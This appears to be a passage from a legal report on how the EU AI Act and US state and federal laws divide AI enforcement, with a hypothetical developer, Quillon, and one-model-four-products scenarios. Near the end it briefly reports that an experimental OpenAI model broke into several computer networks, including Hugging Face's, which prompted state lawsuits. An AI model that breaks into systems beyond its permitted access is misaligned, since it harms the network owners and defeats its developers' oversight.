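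It is much less clear whether the reform reduced gambling harm. Betting by phone was growing at the same time, so the effect of the licences is hard to isolate. Licensing also does little about websites that never apply for a licence, and high taxes or strict limits can make those sites more attractive to players.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Suppose the hospital in Turin won damages from Quillon in an Italian court, and all of Quillon's European assets were in Dublin. An Irish court would normally have to enforce the judgment. Malta has shown that a home state can obstruct enforcement for years, even when its legal position is weak. Member states have less incentive to protect AI companies this way, because none depends on frontier developers as Malta depends on gambling. Ireland relies heavily on taxes from American technology companies, so its incentive could grow, but it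 has passed no law like Article 56A.

Winning the case in the first place would be harder for the hospital than for a gambler. A gambler can show the losses with bank statements and does not have to prove that the casino was careless. Depending on the liability rules for AI products, the hospital might have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack and that Quillon should have prevented it.

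A home state would find it much harder to obstruct fines under the AI Act. Under the TFEU, a Commission decision fining the provider of a general-purpose model is enforceable in every member state. National authorities may check only that the decision is authentic, and only the EU courts may suspend enforcement. There is no public policy exception that a state could invoke through a law like Malta's.

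The threat of losing market access is also stronger in AI, because the EU as a whole is a far more valuable market than Austria. But blocking access protects people less well. An online casino mostly harms its customers and their families, so Austria protects Austrians when it keeps an unlicensed casino out. Keeping Quillon's model out of Italy would not protect the hospital in Turin from an attacker using it abroad.

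## How much choice does the AI Act leave to providers?

The AI Act mostly follows the destination principle. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, in which Article 2(1) applies the Act to every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is established inside or outside the EU. AI companies therefore have no argument like the one casinos in Malta made for years, that a Maltese licence was all they needed to serve the rest of the EU.

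A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that people can use, such as a chatbot built around the model. The provider is the company that develops either one, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Placing a model or system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Quillon did this when it began selling access to its model in Europe.

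Article 2(1) also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems. That clause mentions only systems, so a developer that never places its model on the EU market does not have the Act's duties for models just because people there use the model's output.

A company that sells in the EU therefore has little choice about which rules of the Act apply to it. It has more choice about who enforces them, but mainly for products that other companies build on a frontier model.

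### A representative in the EU

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the authorities. *Article 22* (European Commission, online edition) requires this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 54 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires it for general-purpose models, but exempts free, open-source models whose weights are public, unless they pose systemic risk. Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation contain similar requirements.

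Quillon's representative would have to check that the company had drawn up its technical documentation and met its duties for the model. It would also have to keep the documentation for ten years, give the AI Office information on request, and cooperate with investigations. If it had reason to believe that Quillon was breaking the Act, it would have to end the mandate and tell the AI Office immediately. The AI Office would then have a warning, but would lose its contact in the EU when it most needs one.

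The representative is responsible for its own tasks, but neither Article 22 nor Article 54 makes it liable for the provider's failures. The Act counts representatives as "operators", and member states must set penalties for operators, so a national authority could fine a high-risk system's representative for neglecting its tasks. The separate fines for breaching the duties on models apply only to providers. The Medical Devices Regulation is stricter, because it makes the representative jointly liable for defective devices if a foreign manufacturer has neglected its duties.

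Quillon could therefore appoint a small compliance firm with few assets. The Commission could still fine Quillon directly, but it might struggle to collect from a company with no money in the EU. The Commission's stronger threat would be to take the model off the market.

The representative can be in any member state, and its location does not determine who supervises the provider. The location does affect which national authority receives some information. When the AI Office requests information about a system it supervises, it sends a copy to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. It also passes on reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

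### Who supervises models and systems

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns the work to the AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers, but Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer.

The division of work for supervising AI systems changed in 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* records the original rule, which gave the AI Office a non-exclusive power to supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. A group could easily get around this rule by having one subsidiary develop the model and another develop the chatbot.

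The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), closed that gap. The AI Office now has exclusive power over systems whose model comes from the same provider or from another provider in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). It also has exclusive power over AI that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

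The rule for systems and models from the same group has four exceptions:

- systems related to products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

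National authorities supervise these systems. The third exception is badly drafted, because it applies only "insofar as" the systems fall under a provision that deals with financial services. Read literally, it would hardly ever cover the police or border guards. The drafters probably meant this condition to apply only to financial institutions.

The AI Office's exclusive power covers the provider, but not most of the organisations that use its system. If the hospital in Turin used Quillon's chatbot to sort incoming patients, the AI Office would supervise Quillon and an Italian authority would supervise the hospital.

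An Italian authority that suspected Quillon's chatbot of breaking the Act would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request through Italy's single point of contact. The AI Office would have four months to say whether it intended to use its powers and, if not, why. The deadline applies only to this answer, and the investigation could take much longer. Unlike the GDPR's urgency procedure, the amended Article 75 gives the Italian authority no temporary power of its own in the meantime.

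Quillon's duty to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale cyberattacks applies to the model, not the system. If Italy wanted the Commission to enforce that duty after the attack in Turin, it would have to rely on Article 88, under which even the four-month deadline does not apply.

The hospital could also complain directly about the chatbot. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool for the systems it supervises and a separate channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider through a channel described in a European Commission notice, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may be both the provider's best-informed critics and the ones most dependent on it.

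### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has different powers over models and systems:

| | Duties on models | Duties on systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Request documents and information | Request or order documents and information |
| Technical access | Evaluate the model | Order access to the system and explanations of it |
| Premises | No power to inspect | Enter, search and seal business premises in the EU |
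| Market access | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Restrict or prohibit the system, or order its withdrawal or recall |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalty | None specified | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

A large company's maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives the figures for systems, and *Article 101* gives those for models. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, and the daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million.

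The Commission can fine a model provider that refuses a request under *Article 93*. It may request that the provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or take the model off the market. It may request measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

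The AI Office can inspect only premises in the EU. In a case about the chatbot, it could search Quillon's Dublin office but not the California laboratory where engineers trained the model. The law lets the AI Office use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model. A company's location therefore still has some effect on enforcement in practice, because the AI Office can search more of a developer that has a large European office.

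A home state can do little to protect a company from these inspections. If national law requires a court's permission for a search, the court can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. TikTok, by contrast, persuaded an Irish court to suspend a data protection order. Fines from cases about systems go into the EU budget, and the AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. No single member state has to pay for enforcement that mostly benefits the others.

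These powers apply from 2 August 2026, but many of the duties they are meant to enforce do not apply yet, though the duties on models have applied since August 2025. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the main rules that the AI Office and the national authorities can enforce on systems are the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules. The ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent began to apply only on 2 December 2026.

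### One model in four products

Suppose that Quillon sells its own chatbot and also lets other companies build on its model. A start-up in Lisbon uses the model to rank job applicants, a bank in Milan uses it to assess loan applications, and a company in Munich uses it in a medical device that reads scans. The AI Office supervises the model in all four cases, but the products have different supervisors:

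| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who would supervise Quillon if it made the product itself |
|---|---|---|
| Quillon's chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| The start-up's recruitment tool | National market surveillance authorities | AI Office |
| The bank's credit system | National financial supervisor | Probably the AI Office, with the financial supervisor still responsible for the bank |
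| The medical device | National medical device authorities | National medical device authorities |

The last two rows follow from *Article 74*, which makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems directly connected with a bank's financial services, and product authorities responsible for AI in the products they already oversee. A member state may choose a different authority in either case, as long as it coordinates the work. The same AI could therefore fall under a specialist medical device regulator in one country and a general digital regulator in another.

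The AI Act has no lead authority like the GDPR's, so other authorities could supervise the recruitment tool alongside the Portuguese one. If the start-up also sold the tool in France, the French authority could investigate it without waiting for a Portuguese draft decision. This removes much of the benefit of choosing a lenient home state.

The French authority might still need information that only Quillon has, such as how the model responds to certain kinds of CV. If it could not get this information and so could not finish its investigation, it could ask the AI Office to enforce access. *Article 75* requires the AI Office to pass on, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant. The French investigation of a small Portuguese company would then depend partly on how well the AI Office supervised Quillon, a large company in California.

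### What companies can still choose

A company can change who supervises an AI system by changing who owns or provides the system. If Quillon bought the Lisbon start-up, the recruitment tool would move from national supervision to the AI Office. If Quillon instead let an independent company build a chatbot on Quillon's model and sell it under that company's own name, national authorities would supervise the chatbot, unless it became a very large platform or search engine. But Quillon would lose control of a valuable product, and the AI Office would still supervise the model.

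Close partnerships are harder to classify. Microsoft holds a large minority stake in OpenAI and has built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. In EU competition law, two companies usually belong to one undertaking if one has decisive influence over the other. A minority stake may or may not give it that influence. If the AI Act uses the same test and the two companies are separate undertakings, national authorities supervise an assistant that Microsoft builds on OpenAI's model, unless it is part of a very large service such as the search engine Bing. This would be true even if the companies had not arranged their partnership to get that result.

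National authorities also differ in readiness. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list included single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both required kinds of authority and 12 with proposals still pending. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against late states, but that does not provide an inspector in the meantime. A state without a point of contact may also find it harder to ask the AI Office to act, because formal requests must go through that contact.

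Ireland passed the law for its sectoral system on 21 July 2026, less than two weeks before most of the Act's enforcement rules took effect. According to *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), an announcement by the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, the sectoral regulators can issue notices, prohibit or seize products, and impose fines, subject to independent adjudication and court review. The government planned further legislation in the autumn, partly because the Omnibus had changed the Act.

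The Irish model has an advantage, since a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, but it spreads scarce technical staff across many bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the member states' plans shortly before the August 2025 deadline, found that most states also planned to divide market surveillance among several authorities. A company might prefer a country where the responsible regulator is inexperienced or busy, but under the AI Act it would still have to deal with the authorities in every other member state where it sold its product.

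Regulatory sandboxes offer a more direct choice. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time, following an agreed plan. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act, though the company remains liable for damage to others. Authorities elsewhere should also take the report on the sandbox test into account when they assess the system.

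Every member state must take part in at least one sandbox by August 2027, either its own or one it shares with others. The start-up in Lisbon could look for the one with the best experts, the shortest queue or the mildest conditions. The Commission must adopt common rules to keep the sandboxes from differing too much, but each authority will still write its own guidance and negotiate its own plans. The AI Office may open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, so Quillon would have at most one obvious place to take its chatbot.

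Differences could be larger for cars, aircraft and machinery. Member states may decide whether to allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in these products, and those that do must write their own detailed rules. The Act requires a testing plan and a high level of protection, and states must notify the Commission of their rules first. Even so, a manufacturer could reasonably choose a test site partly for its regulator.

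An approved testing company, known as a notified body, must independently assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A provider under national supervision can generally choose its notified body and pays for the assessment, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, which at least makes the Commission responsible for the choice.

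Companies can also influence when the rules apply. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant rules start, the system stays largely exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid most high-risk duties for longer than one launched a month later. Most AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but a provider could try to extend it by delaying a major redesign or arguing that an update was minor.

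### When one member state objects

Suppose that in 2028 the French authority finds that the Lisbon start-up's tool marks down applicants who took parental leave, while the Portuguese authority sees no problem. *Article 79* and *Article 81* let France act first and settle the disagreement afterwards:

1. The French authority evaluates the tool, because it has sufficient reason to think that the tool threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
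2. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority orders the start-up to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. The start-up has to make the correction everywhere in the EU.
3. If the start-up does not comply, France provisionally restricts or bans the tool on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the law treats the French measure as justified, and the other states must take appropriate measures too.
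5. If Portugal objects, the Commission decides within six months of the French notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it sides with France, every member state must restrict the tool. If it sides with Portugal, France must lift its measure.

France does not normally have to wait for the home state, as it would under the e-Commerce Directive or the GDPR. It can protect people in France while the dispute continues, and Portugal has to object if it wants the restriction lifted.

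The procedure still has weaknesses. It sets no deadline for the first evaluation, which may well take the longest, and an authority without technical staff may never begin one. The start-up can also challenge the measure in the French courts. If the Commission sides with Portugal, people in France lose the protection even if their own authority still considers the tool dangerous.

The Act's preamble, as Springlex reproduces it, lets national authorities use the procedure only against high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules, and only when those systems also present a risk. A provider may sometimes decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive field, but it must document its reasons, and Article 80 lets authorities challenge them. The Lisbon start-up could not use this exemption, because its tool profiles people. Medical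 devices follow their own safeguard procedure if it offers equivalent protection.

The most important limit is that the AI Office has exclusive powers over some tools that companies build on their own models. France could order the small start-up to fix its recruitment tool within 15 working days. If Quillon sold the same tool, built on its own model, the French authority would have to ask the AI Office to act and might wait four months for an answer.

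## Which law prevails when several apply to the same AI system?

If the AI Act does not let France order Quillon to fix a recruitment tool, the French authorities might use French employment law or the GDPR instead. Whether that works depends on how the laws rank. EU law prevails over national law where they conflict. Two EU laws normally both apply, because neither outranks the other. In the United States, federal law displaces conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the states' laws remain in force for now.

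### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The EU based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it replace differing national rules that obstruct trade between member states. Extra national requirements would recreate those obstacles, so the Act's preamble bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework* describes this as displacing inconsistent national approaches.

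Suppose again that Italy wanted every chatbot provider to test its models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The e-Commerce Directive would protect only providers established in other member states from this requirement. The AI Act probably rules out the test even for a company in Milan, at least for the most capable models, because it already requires providers of those models to assess and reduce that risk.

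The Act does leave member states some room:

- They may give workers more protection when employers use AI.
- They may set stricter limits on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.
- They may regulate AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act does not cover.

Article 114 also lets a state ask the Commission for permission to introduce a stricter rule. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to its territory. A model that can attack hospitals anywhere would rarely justify such a rule, because the danger is not specific to one state.

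It is less clear what states may do about systems that the Act regulates only lightly. The provider of a companion chatbot has to ensure that users are told it is an AI, but may have few other duties under the Act. Companies could argue that the EU considered these systems and decided they needed no further rules, so Italy may not add a limit on, say, manipulative design. Italy could reply that the Act never dealt with that problem. The preamble supports the companies' argument, but the CJEU has not settled the question.

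The same uncertainty affects dangerous models that the Act misses. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* points out that a smaller "student" model can learn many of a larger model's abilities while staying below the threshold, because the Commission's guidelines don't count the computing power that went into the larger one. The Commission can still individually classify such a model as a systemic risk. If it didn't, Italy might be unable to regulate the model instead.

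### Italy's AI law

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, was the first broad national AI law in the EU. To avoid a conflict with the AI Act, the Italian parliament required courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the Act. It also included a clause disclaiming any obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. Quillon could cite that clause against an Italian official who demanded more.

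Much of the law deals with matters that the AI Act leaves open. It names the national authorities, for instance, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes of people without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The Act does not harmonise criminal law, and the Digital Omnibus confirms, for its new bans on sexual images, that prosecutors may still charge people under national law as long as nobody is punished twice.

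Two other provisions are more open to challenge. One requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. The GDPR supports part of this rule, because it lets each country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data, and Italy had already chosen 14. But the AI Act contains no similar permission to set an age for using AI at all.

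The law also allows lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only in support of their own work, and requires them to tell clients about it. Italy can defend this as a rule about professions, which member states largely regulate themselves. A company selling software that does an accountant's whole job could argue that Italy is restricting a product the Act allows.

If a national court agreed with the company that the law conflicts with EU law, the CJEU's 1978 *Simmenthal* judgment would require it to refuse to apply the law, without waiting for parliament or the constitutional court. The law would stay on the statute book, and cautious companies might go on obeying it. The Commission can also start infringement proceedings, but the Maltese gambling case shows that a state can keep a disputed law for a long time in the meantime.

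### Notifying draft rules

The EU also tries to catch such conflicts before a member state adopts a law. A 2015 directive requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and draft rules aimed specifically at online services. The state must then normally wait three months while the Commission and the other states examine the draft. A detailed objection extends the wait to four months for online services and six for most products. Malta delayed Austria's gambling law with such an objection. Italy sent its AI bill to the Commission in 2024, and that November the Commission asked for changes to bring it closer to the AI Act.

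A state may skip the wait if serious and unforeseeable circumstances, such as a threat to public safety, make the rule urgent. Italy could probably rely on this exception after an attack on its hospitals, though it would still have to notify the rule.

Courts enforce this duty strictly. In *CIA Security* (1996), the CJEU held that a national court may not apply a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify it. *Unilever Italia* (2000) extended this to rules that a state notifies but adopts before the waiting period ends. Unilever had delivered olive oil to an Italian buyer, who refused to pay because the labels did not comply with a new Italian law. Italy had adopted the law during the waiting period, so the court could not apply it in the payment dispute.

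A sensible rule that is compatible with the AI Act can therefore fail because a ministry did not follow the notification procedure. But in *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver could not escape a drink-driving charge by showing that the Netherlands had never notified its technical rules for breathalysers. Someone who spread deepfakes would likewise gain little from a missing notification. A general criminal law is also safer than a special rule for chatbots, because the duty to notify does not cover laws that affect online services only incidentally.

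Quillon could therefore avoid an Italian rule for chatbots by winning any one of three arguments: that Italy had not notified the rule, that the AI Act already covers the matter, or that, after the KommAustria judgment, the rule cannot bind a provider established in Dublin.

### Several EU laws on one chatbot

The AI Act changes almost nothing in the GDPR. A company has to comply with both, and if it trained its model unlawfully on patients' records, passing every safety test under the AI Act is no defence.

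The amended Act makes two exceptions. The first lets a company use sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity, to detect and correct harmful bias if other data would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Lisbon start-up could use this exception to check whether its recruitment tool disadvantages minority applicants. The second lets companies reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects in regulatory sandboxes.

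The Digital Services Act (DSA) overlaps with the AI Act more directly, because both require companies to assess risks. The AI Act's original preamble presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the AI Act's corresponding duties if the platform manages its risks under the DSA. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A model helping someone build a biological weapon could well be such a risk, since the DSA was written for harms that spread through platforms.

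For AI systems, recital 32 of the Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes the platform's own risk assessment, safeguards and audits under the DSA the "first point of entry". DSA enforcement officials may ask the AI Office for its opinion but do not have to. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them as an article does, so a company probably could not get an AI Office decision overturned merely because the DSA review was unfinished.

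Suppose that a social network with 100 million European users and a headquarters in Dublin builds a chatbot into its app. The chatbot can edit photographs, and users employ it to undress their classmates. The case could develop like this:

1. The network assessed the feature's risks before launch, as the DSA requires, and rated them low. The Commission's DSA officials begin with that assessment. They open proceedings and obtain emails in which engineers warned of exactly this abuse.
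2. The AI Office alone can enforce the AI Act against the chatbot's provider, because the chatbot is part of a very large platform. The emails would help it show that the safeguards were inadequate, but under recital 32 it may use them only if the company agrees. If the company refuses, the AI Office has to request them again under its own powers.
3. The Irish data protection authority investigates the use of the photographs under the GDPR, with its own evidence and timetable.
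4. Prosecutors in several countries pursue users, and perhaps the company, under criminal law.

The DSA officials and the AI Office work in the same department of the Commission, so the company would be deciding whether colleagues may use each other's evidence. The binding articles add to the confusion. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use information it collects under that article "only for the purpose of this Regulation", with no exception for consent. But the AI Office also acts as a market surveillance authority for this chatbot, and Article 77 requires such authorities to exchange information with bodies that protect fundamental rights when necessary to enforce other EU laws. A company could cite Article 75a to object to almost any transfer, and an authority could cite Article 77 in reply.

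The restriction may delay enforcement rather than prevent it, if the reasoning in a 1992 CJEU case about Spanish banks applies here. The court held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission competition inquiry as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about it. They could treat it as a reason to open a case and collect the evidence themselves. But a few months' delay would mean more victims of the photo feature, and a model that helps people attack hospitals might be used in an attack before the authorities had collected their evidence.

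### Punishing a company twice

For the photo feature, regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the DSA, 7% under the AI Act's ban and 4% under the GDPR. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that adds up to €1.7 billion. Recital 32 requires the authorities to take into account any earlier fine for the same conduct and keep the total proportionate, but only once the earlier decision is final. An appeal can delay that for years.

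The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, though the CJEU allows exceptions. The Belgian postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its pricing, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million over the same prices. In *bpost* (2022), the CJEU held that two sets of proceedings can be lawful if they pursue different aims under clear rules, if the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and if the combined penalty fits the seriousness of the offence.

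An enforcer that acts first can lose its fine under this rule. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its manipulated diesel engines. While its challenge to the fine was pending, Volkswagen accepted a €1 billion German penalty, which became final immediately. The CJEU held in 2023 that Italy could not keep its fine if the two penalties concerned the same facts and the authorities had not coordinated sufficiently.

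Volkswagen's penalty was substantial, but the rule gives a company facing several investigations a reason to settle quickly with the most lenient authority and then argue that the others may no longer punish it, which would be another way of choosing a regulator. The argument would fail if the authorities had coordinated properly. It also would not stop them from ordering the company to remove the feature, since such an order is not normally a punishment. No public evidence shows that an AI company has tried this.

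### Federal and state law in the United States

There was little federal law on frontier models when American states began to regulate them. California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to Bowen and Lölfing, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 computing operations must publish a safety framework each year, report on new models and send the state quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

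New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois followed in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the more demanding state bills failed, while those that passed mostly match existing industry practice.

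The federal government has tried several ways to displace these laws. In November 2025, Congress considered pre-empting them in the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed this (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, which is hard while no federal statute covers frontier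 models. Bowen and Lölfing wrote in mid-2026 that these efforts were unsettled.

Companies can also challenge laws in court themselves. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. This argument does not depend on federal pre-emption, and developers could use a similar one against other disclosure rules.

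Congress could settle the matter with a statute, and members have proposed several:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would displace state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could include all three frontier laws.
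- In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, which increase with the size of the developer.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

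Two weeks after news of the Senate draft, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). None of these proposals has become law, and the House bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January. California can therefore enforce its frontier law now, and New York can enforce its own from January.

In July 2026 an experimental model from the frontier developer OpenAI broke into several computer networks, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa's Republican attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers (Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). California issued a subpoena and then sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without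 adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

The suit describes OpenAI as a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old and general legal claim that can lead to a court order to remove the danger. Such an order may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $1 million penalty. Because the claim is not specific to AI, a federal law that displaced only state laws written for AI might leave such a suit alone, but one that displaced every state requirement on model development could end it.

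OpenAI supports some state regulation. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that expects state regulation anyway may prefer one detailed law that other states copy, and it can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a smaller competitor.

### One prevailing law or several

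A single prevailing law would make a developer's duties clearer. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. After a serious incident, the same few safety experts may have to write separate reports to several governments while still trying to contain it. When laws overlap, each authority may also wait for another to act. A company should not have to pay the full penalty under three laws for the same failure.

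But a single law can still be unclear. Many of a provider's duties under the AI Act depend on what counts as one "AI system", and Slaughter and May found that providers still cannot tell where one system ends and another begins. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal so far but opposes passing it as written. It wants Congress to displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

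The main advantage of overlap is that a second authority can act when the first is slow or unwilling. In 2019, Germany's competition authority prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different services without their consent, although Facebook's lead data protection authority was in Ireland. Facebook's owner, Meta, objected that a competition authority had no power to apply the GDPR. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the CJEU held that a competition authority may examine GDPR compliance as part of a competition case, but must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions. Germany could therefore act against conduct that the GDPR's one-stop shop would have left to Ireland, though the court dispute took four years.

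California's suit is weaker evidence because no court has decided it. But it gives a judge a chance to examine OpenAI's testing while Congress cannot agree on a federal rule.

On balance, these cases support having several enforcers more than they support having several sets of technical rules. Courts can cancel or reduce a fine that punishes a company twice, but they cannot undo an attack that a single regulator failed to prevent. The case for pre-emption is also much stronger when the higher-level law regulates the danger. The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both contain safety duties for frontier developers, but if the Justice Department's task force defeated California's law in court before Congress had acted, nothing would replace it.

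## Can a provider escape by training, hosting or releasing models elsewhere?

Every enforcer described so far needs a law that covers the company and some means of making it obey. Suppose that Quillon closes its Dublin office and moves as much as it can outside the EU. The effect depends on what it moves:

| Quillon's choice | Does the AI Act still apply? | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Train abroad, sell in the EU | Yes, though EU copyright law may not | The laboratory is out of reach of EU inspectors |
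| Serve EU users from foreign servers | Yes | Small, unless the company also has no staff or assets in the EU |
| Send only outputs to the EU | Usually for systems, less clearly for models | Most of the evidence stays abroad |
| Publish the weights for anyone to host | Yes, unless Quillon clearly excludes the EU | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Keep the model out of the EU | The duties on models do not | The AI Office has little to enforce |

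### Training abroad

Training abroad helps a company most with copyright. EU law lets a company copy works to train a commercial model unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. American law has no such opt-out and applies only the general test of fair use. Poesen's *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* explains how a developer can exploit the difference. A photographer in Milan may sue Quillon under Italian copyright law, because the EU's rules point to the law of the country whose protection the claimant invokes. But as with Google Books, the claim over the training fails if Quillon copied the photographs elsewhere, for instance by downloading and storing them in California.

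The photo agency Getty Images ran into this problem in Britain when it sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then held that the model itself was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, by contrast, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users, which infringed German copyright. Training abroad is therefore a weaker defence for a model that can reproduce its training data.

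The EU tried to close this gap in the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU from lower standards elsewhere. Some scholars conclude that any model sold in the EU must have been trained in compliance with EU copyright law. They argue, among other things, that the duty to have a policy would otherwise be pointless.

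Quintais (2024), in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, rejects this conclusion. A recital cannot create a duty, and in his view this one goes further than the article it is supposed to explain. He also notes that copyright law treats the copying needed to train a model differently from the later act of offering it in the EU. A company that ignored the recital might violate the AI Act but would not infringe copyright. Poesen agrees with Quintais, and their reading of the text seems the better one, though no EU court has settled the matter.

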